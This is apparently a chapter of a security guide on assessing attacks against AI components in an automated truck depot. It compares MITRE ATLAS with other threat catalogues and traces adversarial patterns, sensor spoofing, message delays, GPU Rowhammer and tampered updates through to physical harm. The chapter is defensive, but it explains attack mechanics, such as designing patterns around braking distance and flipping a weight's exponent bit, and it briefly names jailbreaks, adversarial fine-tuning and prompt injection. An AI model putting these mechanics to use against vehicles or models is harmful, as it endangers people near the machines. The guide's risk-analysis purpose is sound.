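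Dates can show how late an entry was, but finding attacks with no entry requires a second list. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) compared their own list with ATLAS. They describe 11 main attack types and divide one of them into six, which makes 16 attacks. They found that ATLAS lacked five of the 16. The July 2026 ATLAS file now covers some of what was missing.

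| Attack missing in 2025 | What the attacker does | Related text in ATLAS now |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Works out an undisclosed detail about someone in the training data | Invert AI Model mentions reconstructing "sensitive features" |
| Property inference | Learns a general fact about the training data | Infer Training Data Membership includes "global characteristics" of the data |
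| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further so that it loses its safeguards | The entries on obtaining generative AI and on jailbreaks mention it |
| Prompt stealing | Reconstructs someone's prompt from the model's output | No match confirmed |
| Rowhammer | Corrupts stored values by disturbing a computer's memory | No match confirmed |

The first three now have at least partial coverage under other names, so an engineer who searched for "property inference" could wrongly conclude that ATLAS omits it. An analyst should assume the last two are not covered unless a search of the current file finds an entry for them.

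Using the NIST taxonomy alongside ATLAS would have closed most of these gaps in 2025. Kiribuchi and colleagues match four of the five attacks missing from ATLAS to NIST entries. The fifth, adversarial fine-tuning, was in neither catalogue. NIST also lacked code injection, which ATLAS included.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) searched more widely in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. They collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported harms) and 55 from peer-reviewed literature. They used a system built on a language model to extract attack methods, vulnerabilities and affected development stages from over 300 articles.

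ATLAS covers some of the 67 threats, out of 93, that Foundjem and colleagues place beyond it, because a threat in a paper may be one example of a technique that ATLAS already describes in general terms. The 67 include model stealing through commercial language-model services and the leakage of memorised training data. ATLAS has had a general entry on model extraction since 2021, and Kiribuchi and colleagues list an ATLAS entry on data leakage from language models. MITRE has since added more specific material, including a March 2026 entry on resold access to AI services, which attackers can use to copy a model on a large scale.

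The third example is more plausibly new. In preference-guided optimisation, an attacker asks a model to compare candidate inputs and uses its answers to improve the next attempt. ATLAS now covers automated jailbreak generation in general, which is enough to prompt someone to run a test, but it doesn't explain this method.

The automated extraction should also be treated with some caution. The paper wrongly gives GPT-2, a language model, as an example of a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images. The 93 threats are best used as candidates to check by hand.

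### How many attacks are missing at any moment

If new attack classes appear at a steady rate and take an average time *L* to enter the catalogue, the expected number missing at any moment is the rate multiplied by *L*. Suppose 12 classes appear each year and each takes nine months to enter the catalogue. The catalogue is then missing the classes that appeared in the past nine months, an expected 12 × 0.75 = 9. If classes appear independently of one another, the actual number would usually be between 4 and 15.

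The waits need not be equal. Suppose six of the 12 classes enter after three months and six after 15. The mean wait is still nine months and the backlog is still nine classes, but 1.5 of those are quick classes and 7.5 are slow ones. If MITRE added every quick class on the day somebody described it, 7.5 would still be missing. Rapid reports on agents can therefore leave most of the backlog in place if attacks on cameras and other equipment remain slow to enter.

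*L* is hard to estimate. The four lags in the dated table average nearly two years, but only about seven months without the computing-time attack. At 12 new classes a year, the first figure implies about 23 missing classes and the second about seven. Measured lags also tend to be too short, because they leave out the slowest classes, which have not yet entered the catalogue.

The formula counts only classes that eventually enter the catalogue. If another four a year never enter, because they fall outside its scope or nobody supplies acceptable evidence, their number keeps growing and reaches 20 after five years, more than twice the nine that are late.

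Most attack classes missing from ATLAS will not apply to a given site. If one in four could affect the depot, its engineers can expect ATLAS to lack two or three relevant attacks at any time. The estimate doesn't identify those attacks, but it is a reason to continue the analysis after answering every ATLAS entry.

### Working between releases

At each monthly release, the depot's engineers can compare the new ATLAS file with the one they last reviewed. MITRE labels each technique with the platforms it applies to, so the engineers can start with techniques labelled Predictive AI for the pedestrian detector, and Generative AI or Agentic AI for the dispatch assistant. They should compare the text rather than the modification dates, because most techniques are now marked as modified on 27 May 2026 or later, regardless of what changed in them.

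Other sources often list an attack earlier. Zenity maintained its own matrix of attacks on agents before working with MITRE to adapt 14 techniques and sub-techniques for ATLAS. ATT&CK is also worth watching because MITRE added AI-focused techniques, and others for attacks on industrial control systems, in its October 2026 release. Public vulnerability notices, such as CVE-2026-25253 for the one-click OpenClaw flaw, can show whether the exact software in use is affected. For the detector, the engineers will depend more on research papers and supplier notices, since the first rapid report covered only an agent.

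A new attack justifies reopening the analysis if the system has the input, component or permission that the attack needs. Poisoned skills don't matter to the depot while the dispatch assistant has no third-party tools, but if the operator installs one, even old reports about skills become relevant. A run of unexplained truck stops also justifies reopening the analysis, even if nobody has published a new attack. The detector is retrained every three months, which is a convenient time for a fuller review.

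None of this helps with an attack that nobody has described. For that, the engineers can ask what would happen if each output were wrong for any reason. Suppose the dispatch assistant sends a truck to a dock where people are still unloading. A barrier that only the dock crew can open would stop the truck whether the cause was an injected message, a poisoned tool or an ordinary mistake. If the assistant could also open the barrier, a single attack might both send the truck to the wrong dock and let it through.

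Random faults rarely affect every truck at once, but an attacker can choose when to attack and how many trucks to target. The engineers should therefore also ask what would happen if the same output were wrong across all 50 trucks during the busiest hour. And they should ask what an outsider could learn from correct outputs, because attribute inference, property inference and prompt stealing can all succeed without causing a wrong answer.

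## Tracing an attack on a model to physical harm

To learn whether a wrong output could injure someone, an engineer has to trace its effects through the rest of the machine. Threat catalogues help with the start of this path and, for industrial equipment, a little with the end. What happens in between depends on how long the error lasts, how the machine's other software reacts and who is nearby.

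### What catalogues count as impact

MITRE ATLAS describes the tactic Impact as an adversary trying to "manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in, or destroy your AI systems and data". In one Impact technique, Erode Dataset Integrity, the adversary corrupts part of a dataset so that people trust it less and waste resources correcting it.

MITRE's *External Harms* (AML.T0048) is the entry that extends furthest beyond the attacked system, covering financial, reputational, user and societal harm. *Reputational Harm* concerns a loss of public trust in an organisation, for example after a scandal. *Societal Harm* gives the exposure of children to vulgar content as its example. *User Harm* mentions financial and reputational harm to individuals and allows for "a variety of harm types", so an analyst could file a bodily injury there, but none of these definitions mentions bodily injury.

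ATLAS covers physical means of attack. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* lists adversarial patterns on stickers or T-shirts, disguises, decoys, and lights that disrupt a sensor. The depot's engineers can therefore find the patterned jacket in ATLAS, but not the pedestrian injury that results from it.

MITRE's ATT&CK for Industrial Control Systems (ICS), a catalogue of attacks on the computers that run plants and machinery, covers consequences more fully. MITRE defines its Impact tactic to include the "surrounding environment" of the attacked systems, and the tactic had 12 techniques in June 2026. One of them, Damage to Property, covers the destruction of equipment and surroundings and cites a targeted attack on a German steel mill. Severe damage of this kind can result in Loss of Safety, a separate technique in which the adversary compromises the functions that should bring a process to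 a safe state. Another tactic, Inhibit Response Function, covers preventing safety functions and operators from responding to a failure or an unsafe state.

These entries could prompt an analyst to ask questions about the depot that ATLAS would not, such as whether an intruder could disable the trucks' emergency stop or prevent the supervisor from halting a truck. To protect against Loss of Safety, MITRE suggests measures that include mechanical devices such as interlocks, which still work when the software is wrong. But ATT&CK for ICS assumes an adversary who attacks the control system. Someone in a printed jacket never has to touch that system, so ATT&CK for ICS doesn't connect the jacket to the injury, and neither does ATLAS.

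### Why a misclassification is not yet a hazard

The hazard at the depot is a moving truck with a person in its path. "The detector misses a pedestrian" describes only the detector's output, and the missed detection causes no harm if the truck is parked, the person is behind a fence, or something else stops the truck.

If the engineers write "misclassification" in the hazard column, they have to rate the severity of an event that has no severity of its own, and the obvious remedy is a better model. Listing the moving truck as the hazard lets them also consider a lower speed limit or a barrier.

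The engineers can trace the output to the hazard in six steps, asking at each step what could stop the chain and what could make it worse.

| Step | Question at the depot | What could stop the chain | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Does the detector miss the person in one frame? | A sensor that the pattern does not affect | All 50 trucks run the same model |
| Persistence | How many frames in a row does it miss? | The person turns, or the light changes | The pattern faces the camera throughout the approach |
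| Tracking and planning | Does the truck's software still have a record of the person? | The tracker remembers people it has already seen | The tracker ignores new objects until it has seen them several times |
| Control action | Does the truck fail to brake, or brake too late? | A bumper switch cuts the drive | The planner speeds up because the lane looks clear |
| Surrounding conditions | Who is there, and can they get away? | A fence, or room to step aside | Wet ground, a heavy trailer, noise that masks the truck |
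| Loss | How badly does the truck hurt them? | A low impact speed | A dock wall behind the person |

A tracker is software that links detections from successive frames into a record of one object. The planner uses these records to decide where the truck should go and how fast.

A safeguard breaks the chain only if it still works during the attack. The depot's lidar might not protect against a printed pattern, even though lidar measures distance and not colour. The pedestrian detector is a single model that combines lidar with camera images, so a pattern that misleads the model through the camera might cause it to disregard the lidar as well. A separate circuit that stops the truck for any lidar return within a few metres would be a much better safeguard.

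### A pedestrian hidden from a yard truck

The effect of a run of missed frames depends on the truck's stopping distance. In this illustrative calculation, the truck travels at *v* = 6 m/s, takes *t* = 0.3 s to react and brakes at *a* = 3 m/s². The speed is 21.6 km/h, above the yard's 15 km/h limit, to allow for speeding. The stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), or 1.8 m + 6 m = 7.8 m.

If the detector can pick out a person from 20 m away, the truck can travel 12.2 m before it is too late to stop. That takes about two seconds, or 20 frames at ten frames a second. Suppose one detection is enough to trigger braking, and a patterned jacket hides its wearer in 90% of frames. If the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If they are fully correlated, the jacket either works or fails for the whole approach, and the chance of missing all 20 is 90%.

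The same attack success rate can therefore mean very different risks. Real frames fall between the extremes, because successive images show nearly the same jacket in nearly the same light. If misses came in independent blocks of five frames, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.9⁴, or 66%.

Speed and grip change the number of frames.

| Condition (illustrative) | Stopping distance | Usable frames | All missed, independent frames | All missed, fully correlated frames |
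|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² | 7.8 m | 20 | 12% | 90% |
| 6 m/s on wet ground, braking at 2 m/s² | 10.8 m | 15 | 21% | 90% |
| 15 km/h, braking at 3 m/s² | 4.1 m | 38 | 2% | 90% |

Keeping to the speed limit reduces the risk from 12% to 2% if the frames are independent but does not reduce it if they are fully correlated. An operator who relies on a lower speed to give the detector more chances should first check that the frames are independent.

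A tracker can make the truck much less likely to brake in time. Some driving software accepts a new object only after four detections in a row. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance of four in a row somewhere in the 20 frames is only about 0.15%, so the truck would fail to brake in time on more than 99.8% of approaches instead of 12%. But a tracker helps if it already has a record of the person from before the pattern came into view. If it drops an object after six missed frames, it keeps the record for 0.6 seconds. If it drops an object after 40, it keeps the record for four seconds, longer than the whole approach, but the truck will then also brake for people who have already left.

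The calculation assumes a stationary person, constant speed and braking, a sharp limit to the detector's range and the same 90% at every distance, and it ignores any separate lidar stop. It also treats every late detection as a failure, although braking late still reduces the harm. If the detector first registers the person at 5 m, the truck hits them at about 4.1 m/s instead of 6, with less than half the energy. The engineers can correct most of these simplifications with measurements. The most valuable measurement is the longest run of missed frames between 20 m and 8 m.

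### Stop-sign attacks that did not stop working cars from stopping

Researchers have studied these steps mostly on road cars, and for years they seldom went beyond the first. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on AI security in autonomous driving, which contained 54 attacks and nine defences. Only 16 of these 63 (25.4%) were tested for their effect on how the vehicle behaved. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the figure was 7.4%. In a comparable review of drone security, every attack was tested this way.

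Shen and colleagues then ran three published attacks on stop signs in a simulator. Each attack uses a printed pattern to hide the sign from the detector. They tested 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three kinds of lighting and three kinds of weather. Two of the attacks never made the car cross the stop line, and the third did so only at 10 mph, although the attacks looked very strong when judged by the detector alone. One hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 m. The tracker had usually recorded the sign from farther away and kept that record while the pattern hid the sign.

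A simulator can misrepresent a real camera, so the researchers compared detections in the simulator with those from 20 real drives towards one of the attacked signs. The correlation averaged 0.75. This supports using the simulator for this kind of attack, but the comparison tested only detections, not how a full-sized car brakes.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, examined why such attacks fail. They printed attacked stop signs, filmed them from the road from 45 m down to 4 m away, and measured how often each of four detectors missed the sign in each distance band. In a simulator, they deleted the sign from the detector's output at that rate and let the tracker, planner and controls respond. They did ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

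The strongest attack hid the sign in 71% of frames overall, but none of the attacks caused a violation. They worked best at long range, where the sign was small and some detectors often missed it even without an attack. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m, one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had a record of it before the car had to brake. Averaging over all distances obscured how poorly the attack worked in this range.

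The zero may slightly understate the risk, because Wang and colleagues deleted detections at random within each distance band, and misses probably cluster on a real approach. In the yard-truck calculation, clustering raised the chance of missing every frame from 12% to as much as 90%.

### An attack designed around braking distance

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack without this weakness. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears in the camera with size *s* = *fL*/*D*, where *f* is the focal length. As a car approaches at constant speed, its camera therefore records the sign at small sizes for many frames and at large sizes for only a few, with the number of frames at size *s* proportional to 1/*s*². Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns as if every size were equally common. Wang and colleagues used this distribution instead and concentrated on the distances between the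 point where the detector first finds a normal sign and the point where the car can no longer stop.

With both changes, the violation rate rose from zero to around 70% on average. Realistic sizes alone raised it to about 20%, and restricted distances alone to about 28%. The rate ranged from 10% for one detector at 25 mph, even after an extra adjustment, to 100% for the same detector at 35 mph.

The researchers also varied the tracker's settings and the braking. When the car braked at 6 m/s², the original attack on that detector caused no violations with any of the three tracker settings, while the redesigned attack caused them in at least 90% of runs. Good brakes and a tracker can therefore defeat an attack designed only against the detector, but they offer much weaker protection if the attacker also accounts for the rest of the vehicle.

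Older attacks can affect a vehicle's behaviour, despite the stop-sign results. Wang and colleagues tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one.

The 47% is hard to interpret, however, because the researchers give no collision rate for a person in an ordinary shirt, whereas for stop signs they left out conditions in which the car failed even without an attack. One of the three detectors, YOLO v2, has such a short range that it never found a normal stop sign beyond 20 m, so some of its collisions may have had nothing to do with the pattern. Without YOLO v2, the averages are 33% for the original pattern and still 82% for the redesigned one.

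Across all three detectors, the original T-shirt caused more collisions at higher speeds, rising from 7% of runs at 25 mph to 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph, because a faster car has to detect the person from farther away. But in the simulations by Shen and colleagues, the only successful stop-sign attack worked at the lowest speed, 10 mph. A slow car spends more frames close to the sign, where the pattern works well, so the tracker has time to drop the sign. The depot's limit of 15 km/h is close to that speed, so its engineers can't assume that slow trucks are safe from attacks that failed on faster cars.

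### Small errors that make vehicles crash

Other attacks have caused crashes with small changes. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) searched 9,748 papers for attacks with demonstrated effects on a vehicle's behaviour. They kept 21, most of which used simulation. Eighteen concern cars, three concern drones and none concerns trucks. Only one reports crashes into pedestrians.

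These 21 papers cannot show how often attacks succeed, because Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded any paper that reported no failure of the vehicle. They are useful as examples of how an error can spread. In one, researchers painted three white dots on a road. The lane detector took them for a lane marking, and the car followed them towards oncoming traffic. In another, a patch that looked like dirt on the road made a car's lane-centring system steer the car off the road. Neither attack had to hide anything, because a system that steers continuously by a detected line can turn a small error in that line directly into a wrong movement.

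An attack can also cause a crash by delaying a correct output, which an engineer would miss by checking only whether the detector's labels were right. The SlowTrack attack made perception software register many nonexistent objects, and the extra work slowed its detection and tracking. The attack caused vehicle crashes in 95% of cases. At the depot, one extra second of delay would lengthen the stopping distance in the first row of the table from 7.8 m to 13.8 m and halve the time available for detecting someone.

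Adding sensors did not reliably prevent such failures. The attacks in the taxonomy are spread fairly evenly between vehicles that combine several types of sensor and vehicles that use one. In one experiment, a 3D-printed traffic cone with an altered shape escaped both the camera and the lidar, and the vehicle drove into it. This is another reason for the depot to treat its combined detector as one safeguard and not two. (Attackers can also corrupt the sensor's signal itself, for instance with a laser, which calls for different defences.)

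Seven of the 21 papers attack end-to-end models, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering or other controls. A vehicle that uses such a model may have no separate tracker that could keep a record of a pedestrian, so the engineers would have to combine the second, third and fourth steps of the trace and test the network's commands over a whole approach.

The opposing results are compatible. A stop-sign attack has to keep an object out of a tracker's memory until the car can no longer stop, so it can fail at more points than a false lane line or a delay can. For the depot, this means that the success rate against the detector alone is not enough to show whether people are in danger.

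### Recording the chain

Safety and security teams often keep separate records, so they can easily lose the link between an attack and the physical harm it leads to. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes a joint procedure for camera-based perception in highly automated cars. The procedure combines HARA with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the corresponding security method from the car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

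Both analyses start from the same description of the system. The safety analysis then follows the usual HARA steps, from malfunctions to safety goals. For security, analysts list the assets to protect, such as the model's outputs, and the ways an attacker could compromise them. They then rate each threat for impact and feasibility and decide how to treat the risk.

Pavlitska and colleagues apply this to five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to new situations, heavy computing demands, opaque reasoning, implausible outputs and lack of robustness to altered inputs. One robustness threat, for example, is a sticker that makes the network classify a vehicle as empty road. They rate its impact as high because it could cause a crash, its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close, and the overall risk as high.

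The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts, and some seem doubtful given the experimental results. They rate the two timing threats as medium and low risk and would accept the low-risk one with monitoring, yet SlowTrack caused crashes in 95% of cases. Their tables also link the sticker to the potential crash in a single row that leaves out the tracker, the braking distance and the number of missed frames, although the outcome of the stop-sign tests depended on them.

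The depot can keep the joint record and add the missing steps. An illustrative entry for the patterned jacket might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A truck is moving while a person is in its path |
| Safety rating | S3, E4, C3, so level D |
| Threat | Someone wears a jacket whose pattern hides them from the detector |
| Threat rating | Impact high; feasibility medium, since the wearer must get into the yard |
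| Persistence | Unknown; at 6 m/s, 20 missed frames in a row are enough |
| Tracking and planning | The tracker needs four detections in a row to accept a new person |
| Control action | The truck does not brake, or brakes with less than 7.8 m left |
| Surrounding conditions | People work on foot near the docks on most trips |
| Safeguards that the pattern cannot affect | None until the operator fits a separate lidar stop |
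| Safety goal | A truck must stop before it touches anyone in its path |

The safety rating and feasibility need separate lines because only feasibility depends on how easily someone could carry out the attack. If the engineers decided that hardly anyone would wear such a jacket, they could lower the feasibility. The hazard would still stay at level D, because rain or a dirty lens could also make the detector miss a person.

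The engineers can investigate the "unknown" in the persistence row by hanging the jacket on a dummy, driving a truck towards it at several speeds and angles with a barrier in between, and logging every frame. If the detector misses the dummy in scattered frames, the four-detection rule may be the bigger problem, and they can change it in software. If it misses the dummy throughout the approach, they need the separate lidar stop before anyone works near the trucks.

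## Attacks on sensors, networks and computing platforms

The patterned jacket makes the detector give a wrong output. But a model can also respond correctly to the data it receives and still contribute to an injury if someone corrupts its input or its output command in transit. Retraining doesn't help in such cases because nothing is wrong with the model. To find these attacks, engineers have to examine everything the model depends on.

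### Listing what the model depends on

The engineers follow each of the model's inputs back to its physical source and each output forward to the part of the truck that moves. They then add whatever the model needs in order to run, such as a processor, memory, an accurate clock, the file of weights and the system that delivers updates. For every item on the list they ask five questions:

- Could it be false?
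- Could it be late?
- Could it be missing?
- Could it be replayed, so that genuine data from an earlier time arrives as if it were new?
- Could it come from the wrong source?

An illustrative list for the depot might begin like this.

| Dependency | What it provides | One way to corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar returns | Distances to objects | False: another laser creates points where there is nothing |
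| Camera images | The appearance of objects | Missing: glare washes out half the frame |
| Satellite signals | Position and time | False: a nearby transmitter imitates the satellites |
| Yard map | Lanes, walkways and speed limits | Replayed: a truck reloads last month's map, from before a walkway moved |
| Weights file | The detector itself | Wrong source: a truck loads a file that the operator did not build |
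| Graphics processor | Computation and working memory | False: a memory error changes a weight after loading |
| Brake command | The link from software to brakes | Late: other traffic on the truck's internal network holds it up |
| Restart approval | The supervisor's decision | Wrong source: approval meant for truck 12 reaches truck 21 |

If the answer is yes, the engineers ask which control action would change, which leads back to the STPA table of unsafe actions. They also ask what would reveal the problem, and whether that check relies on the same source as the data being checked. For instance, comparing a truck's satellite position with a log from the same receiver would not reveal the problem.

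### False signals to lidar, cameras and satellite receivers

A typical lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the reflection. The distance to the object is *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time, so a reflection that returns after 100 nanoseconds means an object 15 m away. Many lidars cannot reliably distinguish their own reflected pulses from light of the same wavelength from another source. An attacker with a suitable laser can therefore add points where there is no object, or swamp the real reflections so that an object disappears from the data.

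Spoofing a vehicle's lidar is difficult outside a laboratory. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 m, and the attacker has to keep a beam on a small sensor while the vehicle moves and turns. Some lidars also vary the timing of their pulses, which scatters the false points so that they don't form a convincing shape. A truck depot is an easier target than a road in one respect, because the trucks are slow and keep stopping at the same docks.

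The separate lidar stop is a good safeguard against the patterned jacket, but it would fail if someone suppressed the lidar's returns. The bumper switch would still work. The engineers could also make the truck stop if reflections from the ground around it vanished, although wet tarmac sends back less light and would cause some needless stops.

A strong light aimed at a camera can saturate the image, leaving a white patch where a person is standing. A flickering light can put stripes across the picture, because many cameras record it row by row. The attacker needs a line of sight to the lens, and the effect varies with sunlight, angle and exposure settings. (The jacket is a different problem, since a camera that films an altered object is working normally.)

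A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. These signals are very weak at ground level, so a small transmitter nearby can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Software can easily detect jamming because it leaves the receiver without a position, but spoofing produces a wrong position that may look as reliable as a correct one. An attacker can also record genuine signals and rebroadcast them, and a receiver that checks only whether signals are authentic may accept them.

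Other sensors limit what a spoofer can do to a moving vehicle, but they may not catch a gradual change. Suppose the truck's software compares its satellite position with the distance its wheels have covered and raises an alarm if the two diverge by more than 0.5 m in any second. An attacker who shifts the position by 0.2 m each second never triggers the alarm, and after a minute the error is 12 m. A limit on the total divergence would help, but it couldn't be very strict because wheel measurements also become less accurate with distance.

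Researchers have studied attacks that make driving software miss objects much more than attacks that give it a false position. In the review by Shen and colleagues, over 86% of the work targeted perception and no more than 6.2% targeted localisation, the software that works out where the vehicle is. Within perception, 60.0% concerned cameras and 21.5% lidar. The review's systematic search covered papers only up to 2021, so the proportions may have changed.

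Divisions in the literature also hide some hazards. Shen and colleagues note that earlier surveys had covered vehicle sensors and in-vehicle networks without focusing on the AI components that use their data. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level attack as one that manipulates the vehicle's environment, which excludes attacks that delay messages inside the vehicle. An engineer who reads only one kind of survey may learn how to deceive a sensor but not how the vehicle would respond, or the reverse.

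### Delayed messages, altered messages and tampered updates

A correct message can still cause harm if it arrives late. Suppose the supervisor sees a person on the screen and orders a truck to stop. The video is 0.5 seconds old, the supervisor takes one second to react, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to arrive. At 15 km/h, the truck travels 7.1 m in that time and another 2.9 m while braking, for a total of 10 m. If an attacker delays the video and the command by one second each, the total rises to 18.3 m. These figures are illustrative, but at this speed each extra second of delay adds 4.2 m, whatever the cause.

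An attacker can delay messages without reading or changing them, for example by filling the yard's wireless network with traffic. Digital signatures don't protect against this. A signature shows who created a message and that nobody has altered it, but it remains valid if the message arrives late or a second time. The receiver needs a separate way to tell how old the message is.

Shen and colleagues treat delay as an attack on availability, because the rest of the vehicle needs timely outputs from its AI components. The SlowTrack attack slowed the perception software by overloading it with objects, which left signs in the detector's output. An equal delay in the network could be just as dangerous and leave every detection in the log looking normal.

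Altering messages usually requires access to the vehicle's wiring or to one of its components. An attacker with that access may face few other barriers. MITRE's *Techniques*, which lists attacks on computers built into machines, notes that some serial buses (shared wiring over which components exchange messages) have no built-in authentication. Some let any device transmit at any time. A compromised radio unit on such a bus could send messages that appear to come from the braking software. *Techniques* also describes malware that spreads when mechanics move a component from one vehicle to another, a realistic concern for a fleet of 50 identical trucks that share spare parts.

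An attacker could reach all the trucks at once through maps and software updates. A tampered map could raise the speed limit beside the docks or delete a walkway. Signing each map protects against this as long as the signing key is safe, but an attacker could still send the trucks an old map with a valid signature, so the trucks should reject any version older than the one they have. The operator can also limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on two trucks first and watching them for a day.

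### Memory faults in graphics processors

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, and bits there flip from 0 to 1 or the reverse. The program can therefore change data without accessing it directly.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this to a separate graphics processor. They tested three Nvidia processors with error correction off, attacking four memory banks on each for about 30 hours per bank. The attack flipped eight bits in an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out, but none in an A100 in the cloud or an RTX 3080 in a laptop.

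Lin and colleagues found that flipping a single bit could ruin an image classifier. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number with a sign, a 5-bit exponent and a 10-bit fraction. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips tested changed this bit, and each cut the ResNet50 model's accuracy from 80.26% to below 0.1%. The other two changed bits in the fraction, which could alter a weight by at most about 6%, and accuracy barely changed.

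The reported result for each model is the worst of 50 attempts, which took around 30 minutes. For one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough for the average loss to exceed 99% of the original accuracy. Other conditions are harder to meet outside the laboratory. The attacker must run a program on the same processor as the victim, get the victim's data placed over a vulnerable cell, and find error correction turned off. Turning error correction on slowed machine-learning tasks by 3–10%.

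In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used flipped bits to corrupt the processor's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. They could then read or rewrite any of the processor's memory. By changing a single instruction in one of Nvidia's mathematical libraries, they cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights were unchanged, so checking them alone would not have revealed the attack. The attack also gave the researchers full control of the host computer, even when no other customer shared it. It still required error correction to be off, but they found two cloud providers that offered such graphics cards with it off by default.

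Nvidia's main advice was to turn on error correction. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (September 2026) showed that this is no longer sufficient on the A6000. The correction scheme repairs one wrong bit in a block of data and detects two, but may make a wrong repair if there are three. Their more intensive attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of card, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. In the 16 banks they tested with correction off, 387 blocks had two flips and two blocks had three.

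Error correction would still have repaired more than 99% of those flips, but an attacker needs only a few uncorrected ones. On an A6000 with error correction on, an uncorrectable error crashed the processor about once an hour. Recovery in the cloud can take 20 minutes, so a sustained attack could keep a service down for about a quarter of the time. The researchers also gained unauthorised control of an A6000 despite error correction. GPUHammer had recommended error correction as an effective defence only 14 months earlier, so a safety record that relies on such a safeguard should state when it was tested and against which attack.

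All three studies come from overlapping teams at the University of Toronto, and their successful attacks were on workstation cards with one type of memory. A truck may use a different chip. Someone who can already run programs on a truck's computer may have simpler ways to do damage. If the operator rents a shared processor for the quarterly retraining, that processor is a more likely target. A bit flipped there just before the new weights are saved would end up in the file that all 50 trucks load.

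Such a large error should be obvious in testing if the operator tests the finished file on another machine. The operator could also place a dummy beside the charging points and hold back any truck that fails to detect it at the start of its shift. This would catch a ruined detector but not a fault that appears an hour later.

### Inference servers and cloud training

An inference server is software that receives requests, runs a model and returns the answers. The depot's dispatch assistant might use one. If a flaw in the server lets an outsider run commands on it, the outsider could read delivery messages, replace the model or change an answer after the model produces it. Tests of the model would not detect any of this. Because the outsider first has to reach the server, it should accept requests only from the depot's dispatch software. The depot should also use software outside the server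 to check each assignment against fixed rules, such as one that forbids sending a truck to a dock the crew has marked as occupied.

An attacker who controls a cloud training service, or the operator's account on one, could change the footage, the training program or the finished weights. If the operator signs the weights only after downloading them, the signature will match a file that the attacker has already altered. Testing the trained model on footage stored elsewhere would reveal a general loss of accuracy but could miss a flaw that only a particular pattern triggers.

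This attack can require much less specialist skill than Rowhammer or lidar spoofing, because a stolen password may be enough. Criminals already get into AI systems through ordinary security failures, such as the services left exposed by mistake in the ShadowRay case.

### What ATLAS, ATT&CK and the Embedded Systems Threat Matrix cover

ATLAS includes some of these attacks. Its Physical Environment Access technique covers adversaries who influence a model through the place where it collects data, and AI Supply Chain Compromise covers tampering with the hardware, software, data or models that a developer obtains from others. Engineers should use ATT&CK alongside ATLAS for ordinary break-ins, as MITRE intends, but neither catalogue was designed for the small computers inside a vehicle.

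*Embedded Systems Threat Matrix* (Zuniga, Janson et al., 2025) set out MITRE's matrix of the same name (ESTM) in August 2025, and MITRE (2026) announced it publicly on 20 January 2026. The October 2025 release had 218 techniques and 13 tactics, according to MITRE's page *The Embedded Systems Threat Matrix*. MITRE developed ESTM with a US Air Force office responsible for protecting weapon systems, and many entries refer to aircraft, pilots and avionics, so the depot's engineers will have to translate those entries into terms that fit their own equipment.

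An ESTM entry is weaker evidence of a real attack than an ATLAS technique labelled Realized, because ESTM includes proofs of concept and theoretical techniques, according to MITRE's *Embedded Systems Threat Matrix* overview. Including them helps with finding possible causes but makes the catalogue less useful for judging how likely those causes are. ESTM also offers no specific guidance on mitigations, but the engineers can use EMB3D, a separate MITRE catalogue that links threats to embedded devices with security measures.

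The table shows the closest entries for the attacks discussed above.

| Attack | Closest entries | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| False lidar returns and camera interference | ATLAS: Physical Countermeasures; ESTM: Non-Self Originated Sensor Signal | How the signal changes what the vehicle detects |
| False satellite position | ESTM: Positioning, Navigation and Timing Geofencing | The false position itself, since the entry is about malware that starts working at a chosen place |
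| Altered or blocked messages | ESTM: Unauthorized Command Message, Block Command Message, Block Reporting Message | Little |
| Delayed messages | ESTM: Denial of Service | Delays too short to look like a failure |
| Tampered maps and updates | ATLAS: AI Supply Chain Compromise; ESTM: Supply Chain Compromise | Genuine files that are out of date |
| Memory faults in graphics processors | ESTM: Fault Injection | Faults caused by an ordinary program, since the entry covers power and electromagnetic interference |
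| Flawed servers and stolen cloud accounts | ATLAS and ATT&CK: Exploit Public-Facing Application, Valid Accounts | The physical effect on a vehicle |

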